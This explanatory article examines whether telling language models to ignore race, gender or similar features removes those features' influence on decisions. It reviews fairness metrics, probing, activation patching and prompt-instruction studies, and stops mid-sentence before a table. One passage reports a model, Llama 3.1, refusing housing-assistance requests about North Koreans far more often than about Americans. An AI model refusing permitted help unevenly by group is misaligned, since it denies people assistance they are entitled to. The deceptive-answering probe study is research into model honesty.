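# Can telling a language model to ignore a feature remove that feature's influence on its decisions?

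## What it means to remove a feature's influence

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a flat. The text they supply often contains information that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's race, the user's opinion, or a fact that became known only after the event. An easy and common remedy is an ignore instruction, a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to use that information. Whether this works depends partly on what "not using" information means.

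In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to score applications for a $10,000 loan over 36 months on a scale from 0 to 100. Every applicant earned $50,000 a year, paid $500 a month on existing debts, and had a credit score of 680 and $5,000 in savings. The applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education each varied independently of the others. Women scored 0.53 points higher than men on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.81, and 16 of the 18 models gave women higher scores on average. The gap is small, but the applicants' finances cannot explain it because they were identical.

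Chupilkin did not try an ignore instruction. Suppose the bank adds one: "Please IGNORE all gender and race information." Christian and Mazor (2026) used this wording for a different set of decisions in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. What would have to be true of the new scores for the bank to say that gender no longer matters?

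### From a prompt to a yes or a no

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Dozens of layers then update these lists, called activations, one after another, and each layer can add information from other tokens to a token's list. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. It then converts the logits into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", a researcher with access to these probabilities can see how likely each answer is before the model writes anything.

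Many studies express the result as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". With the formula above, this is simply the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no":

log-odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = logit(yes) − logit(no)

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, log-odds of 1.0 correspond to a 73% probability of "yes" and 3.0 to about 95%, while negative values favour "no". Log-odds can show a shift even when the likelier answer stays the same. If a model goes from 1.5 to 0.5, "yes" is still its likelier answer, but the probability of "yes" has dropped from 82% to 62%. At the extremes, a large change in log-odds may have hardly any practical effect. Going from 5.0 to 8.0, for example, raises the probability of "yes" from 99.3% to 99.97%.

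An ignore instruction adds tokens to the prompt without deleting any, so the word "woman" still passes through every layer. In most current language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the instruction comes after the description of the applicant, as it did in Christian and Mazor's prompts, it doesn't change the activations at the word "woman". It can only change what information from that word reaches later tokens and how the model uses that information.

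### Influence as a difference between two prompts

The applicant's gender is a feature, a piece of information that may affect the decision. A feature's causal influence is how much the decision changes when only that feature changes. To measure gender's influence on the loan decision, one runs the request once with "man" and once with "woman", then subtracts one result from the other. The two prompts form a counterfactual pair, and the average difference over many pairs is the group gap.

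A loan officer cannot read the same file twice as if for the first time, but a model can start afresh on each prompt. Christian and Mazor point out that researchers can therefore identify bias in a single decision by a model, while for people they can usually establish it only across many decisions.

Subtracting one group's result from the other's doesn't show whether mentioning gender moves the decision for both groups, though. That requires a comparison with a prompt that leaves gender out. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison, using six models' recommendations about school students described with one of 14 demographic labels or simply as "a student". When the description was negative and vague ("inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", with no grades), the models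 rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. For gifted programmes, on a four-point scale, ratings were 0.56 higher for African American boys and 0.52 higher for Asian girls. These two groups differed by only 0.04, so comparing them only with each other would miss most of the labels' effect.

Effects are not always this large. The average shift, in either direction, was 0.19 for vague descriptions but only 0.07 for concrete records such as grades and attendance. One of the six models, GPT-5.2, showed no significant overall shift for 13 of the 14 labels.

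A little notation keeps the two effects apart. Let *b* be the blinded decision: the log-odds the same model gives when the feature is absent from the prompt. Let *m* be the effect of mentioning the feature, averaged over its two values, and *v* the difference between the values. Then

group A receives *b* + *m* + *v*/2

group B receives *b* + *m* − *v*/2

Subtracting B from A gives *v*. The effect of the mention cancels out, so comparing the groups cannot reveal it, however large the sample.

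### Influence through other information

Deleting the word "woman" does not guarantee a decision independent of gender. The file may still contain a first name, a women's college or a career break after a birth. Each is a proxy, information from which a model can infer the feature. An applicant's writing style may also be a proxy. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of language models, tests whether models treat people differently when linguistic style is the only clue to who those people are.

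The standard illustration of the problem comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), in which a hypothetical insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer uses car colour but not race to set its prices, it will overcharge that group.

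Telling the insurer each driver's race can solve this. Suppose the preference for red is *X* = α*A* + β*U*, where *A* is race and *U* is aggressiveness, and accidents depend on *U* alone. The insurer can recover *U* only by knowing both *X* and *A*, because it has to subtract the part of the preference that comes from race. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model like this one, an ordinary regression on both variables makes that correction automatically. So the decision made without knowing race can be the unfair one, and a language model that perfectly obeyed an instruction to ignore race would reproduce it.

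Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision stay the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that depends on group membership, including the color of their car, had changed too. A counterfactual pair of prompts changes one word and keeps the car red, so it measures only direct influence. Neither test suits every purpose. A bank that writes "ignore gender" has to decide whether it also wants the model to ignore the career break, because the instruction doesn't specify this.

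### Four standards

Even for direct influence alone, "the model ignored it" can mean at least four things:

1. There is no group gap. Averaged over all cases, the two groups get the same log-odds.
2. There is no difference within any counterfactual pair. In each single case, changing the feature leaves the decision where it was.
3. Every decision equals the blinded decision, for both groups.
4. The activations hold no trace of the feature. A probe, a small classifier trained to read the feature from the activations, does no better than guessing.

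The group gap here holds everything else equal. Demographic parity, a better-known criterion, instead compares approval rates between actual groups of applicants, whose incomes and debts may differ.

If every decision equals the blinded one, all the pairs agree, and if all the pairs agree, the group gap is zero. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose two invented loan applications each have blinded log-odds of 1.0. On the first, naming group A raises the log-odds to 1.5 and naming group B lowers them to 0.5. On the second, the effects are swapped. The average gap between the groups is zero, although neither pair agrees. If the bank then adds an ignore instruction and every applicant gets 3.0, both pairs agree, but every decision differs from the blinded one.

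| | Blinded | Group A | Group B | A minus B | Average distance from blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one, no instruction | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| Case two, no instruction | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Case one, with instruction | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Case two, with instruction | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Before the instruction, the average gap between groups is zero because +1.0 and −1.0 cancel, yet the feature moved all four decisions. An auditor who checked only the average would find nothing wrong. But in case one, an applicant from group B has a 62% chance of approval, while an otherwise identical applicant from group A has an 82% chance. An opposite gap in another case does not help the applicant from group B. Christian and Mazor similarly argue that when a model sides with the user in some disputes and against the user in others, the errors do not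 offset each other because they harm different people. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, similarly separates causal measures that quantify discrimination across groups from counterfactual fairness, which applies to the individual.

After the instruction, the decisions in each pair agree perfectly, but each is now 2.0 from the blinded decision, four times as far as before. Everybody has a 95% chance of approval, compared with 73% under the blinded decision. A model that approved every loan would also pass the pair test. In the notation above, the average distance from the blinded decision within a pair is the larger of |*m*| and |*v*|/2. The instruction reduced *v* to zero but raised *m* to 2.0. This is why decisions need to be compared with the blinded one, as Christian and Mazor do, as well as with each other.

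The distance, however, does not show what caused the shift. The instruction might make the model more generous even when there is nothing to ignore. Adding the same sentence to the blinded prompt would test this. If that prompt also yields 3.0, the wording of the instruction accounts for the whole shift and the feature for none of it. The bank still has a problem, since its lending decisions have changed, but gender no longer influences them.

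Requiring that no trace of the feature remain in the activations is a different kind of standard, because it concerns the information in the model rather than its decisions. A model may keep the applicant's gender available through every layer in order to write "she" in a letter, and make no use of it in the decision, so a trace doesn't prove influence. A failed probe doesn't prove that there is no trace, since later layers might extract the feature in a way that a simple classifier cannot. Even if the feature were gone from everything that feeds into the answer, the pairs would agree but might still agree on 3.0. An ignore instruction can never meet a strict reading of this standard, because the word is in the prompt and the activations at that word encode it. At most, the trace could be gone by the time the model computes its answer.

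### How people manage the same task

People are often bad at setting aside what they know. Psychologists have studied this mainly as hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened. In a common experiment described in *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), some participants learn how a football game ended and must then disregard the result and estimate the home team's chances. Others make the estimate without seeing the ending, which is the human equivalent of a blinded decision. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. According to *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012), attempts to reduce the bias made no significant difference in that meta-analysis, and warning people about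 it and asking them to avoid it does not help either. Asking people to explain how the event might have turned out differently may help more. Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective, but Wu and colleagues count significant reductions on only 10 of 18 questions, and increases on 2. Courts rely on the same ability when a judge tells jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that the instruction does not effectively eliminate the evidence's impact on verdicts, although jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason. A more recent experiment, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), included mock jurors who never heard the inadmissible evidence, which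 was an old conviction. Jurors who heard it without any objection convicted at about the same rate as those who had not heard it, so there was no measurable influence for the judge's instruction to remove.

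## How tests detect influence that remains

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of CVs that list the same jobs and qualifications under different names. Tests of language models use the same idea.

### From template to error bar

Several later studies build on a procedure that Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). The researchers had a language model write 96 templates for decisions such as approving a loan, offering a job or granting parole. Each template describes a person, leaves blanks for age, race and gender, and ends with a yes-or-no question. They rejected 26 templates, some because "yes" was not clearly good for the person. In the remaining 70, "yes" always favours the person, so higher log-odds of "yes" mean better treatment. The researchers filled these 70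 with every combination of nine ages, five races and three genders, which made 9,450 prompts.

For each prompt, Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. They also checked that the two together made up more than 99% of the total probability on average, because log-odds depend only on the ratio between them. Where a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can repeat the question. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, sent each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times. They asked for numbers, such as a price or a salary, because a yes-or-no answer may be too coarse to show a small difference.

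The next step is to compare the answers. Let *y*ᵢ(A) and *y*ᵢ(B) be the log-odds in scenario *i* for the two values of the feature, let *b*ᵢ be the blinded decision, and let *N* be the number of scenarios. Then

difference in scenario *i*: *d*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ(A) − *y*ᵢ(B)

group gap = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ

standard error of the gap = *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *d*ᵢ

distance from the blinded decision = (1/*N*) Σ ½(|*y*ᵢ(A) − *b*ᵢ| + |*y*ᵢ(B) − *b*ᵢ|)

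Christian and Mazor measure this distance with eight combinations of race and gender instead of two values, and their blinded prompts refer to the person as "they". Here is an invented example with four scenarios:

| Scenario | Blinded | Woman | Man | Woman minus man | Average distance from blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| Job offer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0.5 |
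| Flat | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Scholarship | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | | | | **+0.3** | **0.4** |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.53, so the standard error is 0.53/√4, or about 0.26. With only four scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 1.1, and the gap could easily be zero. If 70 scenarios had the same average and spread, the standard error would be 0.06 and the interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.43. Subtracting within each scenario first makes this precision possible because it removes differences between scenarios, such as the scholarship being an easier "yes" than the flat for everybody.

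Sending more versions of the same scenario narrows the interval much less. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. Versions of the same application share its strengths and weaknesses, so the researchers grouped them by original application when they calculated the error bars. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Without such a check, a gap of zero between groups could mean that the model had not recognized the applicants' race or gender.

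### Edits that should not matter

Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the text itself, and either could cause a difference between the two answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that such a swap therefore needs a control edit of the same size that should have no effect.

Researchers took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant and swapped the gender in each. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. As a control, the researchers reworded one sentence instead, and the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after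 the rewording. This difference was statistically significant, but it was only 1.4 percentage points.

The size of a control edit can affect how many answers change. In a separate test, rewording 5% of a prompt's tokens flipped about 6% of a model's answers to one medical question, and rewording 60% flipped 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore had another language model write paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the swap, to within half a percentage point where possible. If a swap changed one word, the paraphrase also changed one word, such as "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". As a simpler control, they put an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt.

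For each case, they then calculated

Δᵢ = change in the answer after the swap − change in the answer after the control edit

and tested whether the average was above zero. They applied this to *MedPerturb*, a set of 100 patient descriptions on which an earlier study had reported that gender and writing style affected models' advice. With four kinds of edit, three medical questions, five measures of change and two models, there were 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for a version full of exclamations and words like "really", and all on the smaller model. Neither swapping the patient's gender nor removing it changed the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did.

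The result for removing gender also matters for the distance from the blinded decision. Blinding a prompt changes its wording, and shifts up and down cannot cancel because the distance averages absolute values. A model whose decisions depended on wording but not on gender would therefore still show a positive distance. The distance is most informative when compared with the distance that a harmless edit of the same size produces.

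A test this strict might miss real influence, so Yang and colleagues tried it on cases where they knew what to expect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers. The method also found a real bias in short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Hardly any answers flipped, because the model was usually very sure of the profession, so counting changed answers would have made the bias look almost nonexistent.

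They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the 70 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 comparisons by race, gender or age showed an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing.

These tests compare the size of the shifts and disregard their direction, so we can't conclude from them that the model treated the groups equally. Suppose that naming a race raised the log-odds by 1.0 in every scenario, while paraphrases raised them by 1.0 in half the scenarios and lowered them by 1.0 in the other half. The shifts would be equally large, but only the race label would produce a group gap. Yang and colleagues report the average shift for each group but do not test it against the average shift from paraphrases.

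A consistent direction is not enough to show that a feature has influence either, because harmless edits can also push decisions one way. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant. By the same standard, paraphrases significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons. A convincing test would compare the gap between groups with the average shifts that several different control edits produce, each measured in its own direction. Yang and colleagues also note that a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which makes their test harder to pass. A null result means that the swap had no more effect than the control, so some influence may remain.

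### Templates that state the group

Even a well-controlled swap may measure the model's response to an unusual phrase. People often write "a Black president" but seldom "a white president," a pattern linguists call markedness. Writers name the group when it departs from what they treat as the default.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, looked for signs of this by having models classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Each sentence named one of six racial groups. For example, "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" is neutral whatever the race. They used three sets of templates to test ten models that they had trained further for the task, and one of those sets to test six models through prompts alone. Many models wrongly classified sentences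 about white people as negative more often than the average for all groups, and as positive less often. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against white people. They suggest that the training text so rarely labels people as "white" that these sentences are unfamiliar to the models. They did not test this explanation, which would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels all groups equally often. Their results for gender and sexuality offer some support, because the usually unlabelled groups stood out there too.

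Whether this counts as a measurement error depends on how people will use the model. If a bank's form states "Race: white", the model's reaction to the label affects real applicants, whether it comes from prejudice or from unfamiliar wording. But the same result would be a poor guide to how the model treats applicants whose race it infers from their names. Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with both explicit labels and names. The advantage for non-white applicants was much smaller with names, and for Black applicants it was no longer statistically significant.

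Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a white CEO" to measure the effect of the label itself. This is the comparison with a blinded decision, but the unlabelled CEO is not neutral if the model tends to treat an unspecified person as white, or as a mixture of groups in unknown proportions.

### What averages and dropped answers conceal

Averaging across scenarios can hide opposite effects because they partly cancel. In the invented table above, the average favours women, but the decision about the flat favours men. Reporting each scenario separately reveals such reversals, but a single reversal may come from that scenario's wording, so the scenario should be tested in several rephrasings before anyone treats the result as a bias against women. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of their 70 decisions. The effect for Black people compared with white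 people was almost always positive, so little cancelled out in that average.

Refusals pose a different problem. Many auditors delete them before scoring the other answers. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models what to do in situations, such as a request for housing assistance, involving Americans or North Koreans with a current or past mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Deleting the refusals would remove the clearest difference in treatment from the data. Keeping them did not solve this, because the automated tools for detecting bias mostly rated a polite refusal as harmless. With one word list, including the refusals made the group that Llama refused more often look less disadvantaged.

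Small technical choices also affected the result. The researchers' first filter searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals with a curly one, all to prompts about North Koreans. Correcting the filter raised the measured refusal rate for North Koreans from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for Americans. Only one of the three models behaved this way, but *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models with harmful requests and also found that refusal rates were often higher when the request concerned a historically marginalised group.

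Log-odds can hide refusals too. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, "no" 10% and the opening words of a refusal 60%. The log-odds are ln(30/10), about 1.1, the same as for a model that answers "yes" 75% of the time and never refuses. So it matters that "yes" and "no" together make up nearly all of the probability. Where they don't, Kashif and colleagues propose reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the other results.

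### Changing the activations

Swapping words in a prompt shows whether a feature affects the decision, but not where in the model this happens, so researchers look at the activations. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the applicant's gender, but it cannot show that the model uses that information.

Suppose one layer holds just two numbers: *g*, which is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and *q*, which represents the applicant's finances. The later layers calculate

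log-odds = *u* × *g* + *w* × *q*

A probe that reads *g* identifies the gender correctly every time, whatever the value of *u*. Gender has no effect on the decision if *u* is 0, but if *u* is 0.4, women score 0.8 higher than men with the same finances. The activations in this layer are identical in both cases because *u* belongs to the later layers. The only way to discover gender's effect is to change *g*, leave *q* alone and see whether the answer changes.

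One way to do this in a real model is activation patching. The researcher runs the prompt with "woman" and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token. Then the researcher runs the prompt with "man", inserts the saved activations at the same place and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. The share of the difference that passes through this place is

(patched result − result for "man") / (result for "woman" − result for "man")

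In the invented loan application, the man has log-odds of 0.8 and the woman 1.6. If patching one location in the model raises the man's log-odds to 1.4, that location carries three-quarters of the effect.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) applies this technique to a model that writes descriptions of patients. The researchers inserted activations from the word "male" at the name of the disease, multiple sclerosis, in layer 18. The patient in the text became a man and the rest of the description hardly changed, but this only worked when they at least doubled the normal strength of the inserted activations. The result shows that activations at this position can determine the patient's gender, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do.

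The other approach is to remove the feature. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a test of this kind with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They chose a grammatical property, erased everything in BERT's activations that a series of simple probes could use to read it, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right words. Before the erasure, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

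Erasing anything may do damage, so they also removed an equal number of directions chosen at random. (A direction here is one weighted combination of the numbers in the activations.) All figures in this table are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Words right after erasing the property | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
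| Where a phrase starts | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could read phrase starts fairly well, but erasing them did no harm, so BERT was not using them at that point. Erasing the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT did use them. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because erasing them took 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as destructive. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much its removal mattered. The effect of removal also depended on the task, since erasing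 phrase starts did slightly reduce BERT's accuracy when it had to predict words that the researchers had hidden from it.

More recent work on larger models finds the same gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B while the model follows an instruction to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of components and compared those the probe relied on most with those the model's answer was most sensitive to. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that were in both sets changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

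A feature may begin to affect the output well after the layer where a probe reads it best. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a model represents a user's expertise. A probe read this most easily at layer 8, but changing the representation had no effect on the output until near layer 36. There was no such delay when the prompt stated the attribute outright, so the delay may apply more to features that the model infers from a proxy. A probe can also fail on activations that do affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing some activations changed the answer even though a probe could recover little about the count from them.

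Even after a successful erasure, mentioning gender at all may affect the decision. In the two-number example, setting *g* to 0 gives both applicants the midpoint between their scores. For the invented loan application, that midpoint is 1.2, while the blinded decision is 1.0.

### Comparing estimates with known effects

When researchers use erasure to estimate how much a feature matters, they usually have no correct answer to compare the estimate with. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that supplies one. They wrote equations for how facts about a person depend on each other. In the data on job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the candidate's quality. GPT-4o then turned each set of facts into a text.

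The researchers created each counterfactual by changing one fact, updating everything that depended on it, and having GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same background details and structure. Changing an applicant's gender may therefore also change their education, as in counterfactual fairness. The effect of the change on a model is its prediction for the new text minus its prediction for the old one.

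Toker and colleagues compared several ways of estimating these effects without seeing the counterfactual text. They measured each method's error and how often it correctly ordered the effects of two changes. The best method, matching, looked for an existing text that was similar but had the other value of the feature. Its average error was 0.34, and it got the order right 74% of the time. The researchers could use LEACE, an erasure method, only on models with accessible activations and only in one dataset, where the task was to identify a disease from symptoms. There, LEACE had an error of 0.65 and got the order right 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while matching had an error of 0.36 and got it right 75% of the time. These figures show that an erasure experiment can give a poor estimate of a feature's effect even when the erasure works as designed. They do not show how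 badly LEACE would do on a hiring decision, because erasing a symptom is not the same as erasing an applicant's gender.

The benchmark also measures how strongly demographic features affect models' predictions without any ignore instruction. When Toker and colleagues changed the gender in job applications, GPT-4o's predictions moved by 0.21 on their scale, compared with 0.37 for the effect built into the data. They suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias explain the low figure. But in data about violence against nurses, changing the race moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.72, compared with a built-in effect of 0.48. Low sensitivity to demographic features in one task therefore doesn't guarantee low sensitivity in another.

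## Telling a model to ignore race or gender

Researchers have tested telling models to ignore race and gender more than most other features, usually by checking whether the gap in decisions between groups shrinks. The gap shrank a great deal in two early tests. In later tests, with other models and more realistic prompts, gaps remained and sometimes grew.

### Early successes

In December 2023, after measuring the gaps in their 70 kinds of decision, Tamkin and colleagues reran the prompts with various sentences added at the end. Without these sentences, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and disfavoured older people. The researchers expressed each gap as a discrimination score, the difference in the log-odds of "yes" from those of an otherwise identical 60-year-old white man, so a score of 0 means no gap.

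One short added sentence said it was "really important" that demographic characteristics not influence the decision, and two variants repeated "really" two or four times. Another short one stated only that the user did not support affirmative action.

Two longer instructions achieved some of the best results. "Illegal to discriminate" told the model to avoid both "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups" and negative discrimination against them, and warned of legal consequences. "Ignore demographics" said that the full profile was included because of a "technical quirk in our system" and that using protected characteristics was illegal. It then asked the model to imagine a redacted profile and make the decision it would have made from that.

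With either of these instructions, the average score across seven attributes was about 0.15. A shift of 0.15 raises a 50% chance of a "yes" to 54%. An average can hide gaps in opposite directions, but the scores for the separate groups were also often close to zero.

Part of this reduction may have little to do with the content of the instructions. Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the questions in other styles without asking the model to ignore anything. A formal bulleted list narrowed the gaps, and emotional language widened them. The scores varied about as much between styles as between instructions. The researchers did not test a neutral sentence of the same length, which would have helped separate the effect of the instructions' content from the effect of changing the prompt.

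They checked whether the instructions had made the decisions useless, since a model that answers "yes" to everyone has no gap between groups. With the two longer instructions, the decisions had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, so the model still distinguished between stronger and weaker cases.

This correlation doesn't show that the instructions removed the influence of race, gender and age, because those features had already influenced the original decisions. An instruction with no effect whatsoever would score 100%. Suppose that blinded log-odds vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 2, and that a feature adds 0.5 for half the people and subtracts 0.5 for the other half. If an instruction removed the feature's influence perfectly, the correlation with the original decisions would be

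2 / √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.97

Most of the variation comes from differences between scenarios, so the correlation is high whether the instruction works perfectly, fails completely or makes the model far more generous. For example, if the instruction removed the influence but also added 2 to everybody's log-odds, the correlation would still be 0.97. Only a comparison with the blinded decisions could distinguish these cases.

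The other early success concerns mortgages. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (July 2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real American loan applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and its interest rates were 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced the approval rate by as much.

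The researchers then put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. The approval gap disappeared at all three credit scores. The gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, to 14 basis points. This was the first wording they tried. A more legalistic one, "Make sure you comply with the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. (ECOA is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending.)

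Asking the model to use no bias also lowered white applicants' interest rates by about 11 basis points, so it changed more than the gap between racial groups. It did not significantly change how the model treated older people. In a separate experiment without the request, the model gave 70-year-olds rates 17 basis points higher than it gave 30-year-olds. "No bias" doesn't name a feature, and the model may have applied it mainly to race.

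### Small models that admit everyone or no one

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested instructions based on several of Tamkin and colleagues' ideas and got very different results. They used two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit invented university applicants based on their grades, activities and recommendation letters. The only clue to race was the applicant's name.

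To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave each profile an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a white name in turn, and counted each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. They took the standard deviation of each profile's four decisions, averaged these over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A bias score of 0 means that the name never changed the decision, and 50 means that the four names always split two against two. Unlike in a group gap, opposite effects in different profiles don't cancel out in this score.

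| Added sentence | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: admitted | LLaMA: bias score | LLaMA: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 14.2 | 52% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 0.9 | 99% |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% | 0.1 | 100% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.0 | 0% | 16.5 | 80% |
| "Very important" that demographics not influence this | 5.5 | 4% | 0.0 | 100% |
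| The same, with "very" twice | 4.5 | 3% | 0.0 | 100% |
| The same, with "very" four times | 0.1 | 0% | 0.0 | 100% |

The low scores in this table don't show that the instructions worked, because Gemma treated the four names alike only when it rejected nearly everybody, and LLaMA only when it admitted nearly everybody. When Gemma still admitted a reasonable share of applicants, asking it not to discriminate made the bias worse. Results for hiring were similar. "Do not discriminate" raised Gemma's bias score from 8.6 to 20.3, and four of the six instructions made it reject every applicant.

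The way Nguyen and Tan chose their prompts may have contributed to this. They needed prompts that produced racial differences, because their main aim was to find and edit the activations that represent race. They also adjusted details such as the university's stated acceptance rate until each model neither accepted nor rejected too many people. Gemma's prompt, for example, described a university that admits 1% of applicants. Any extra sentence might upset this balance, whatever it asked for. The results show that an ignore instruction can go badly wrong in a very small model, but they are weak evidence about larger ones.

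### Company details and a "top 10%" rule

A harder test for larger models came in June 2025 from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models whether to interview the applicants behind more than 100 real IT résumés, changing the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

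1. a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
2. Tamkin and colleagues' "Illegal to discriminate", almost word for word
3. a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as unnecessary job requirements that might exclude protected groups
4. a long statement of principles, which warned against favouring any group, "regardless of direction"

When the prompt contained little more than the résumé and an instruction, the racial gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some prompts they also asked the model to write one or two sentences of reasoning before its answer, or told it to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose Black candidates than white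 candidates with the same résumé, averaged over the four instructions. The company in these prompts was Meta.

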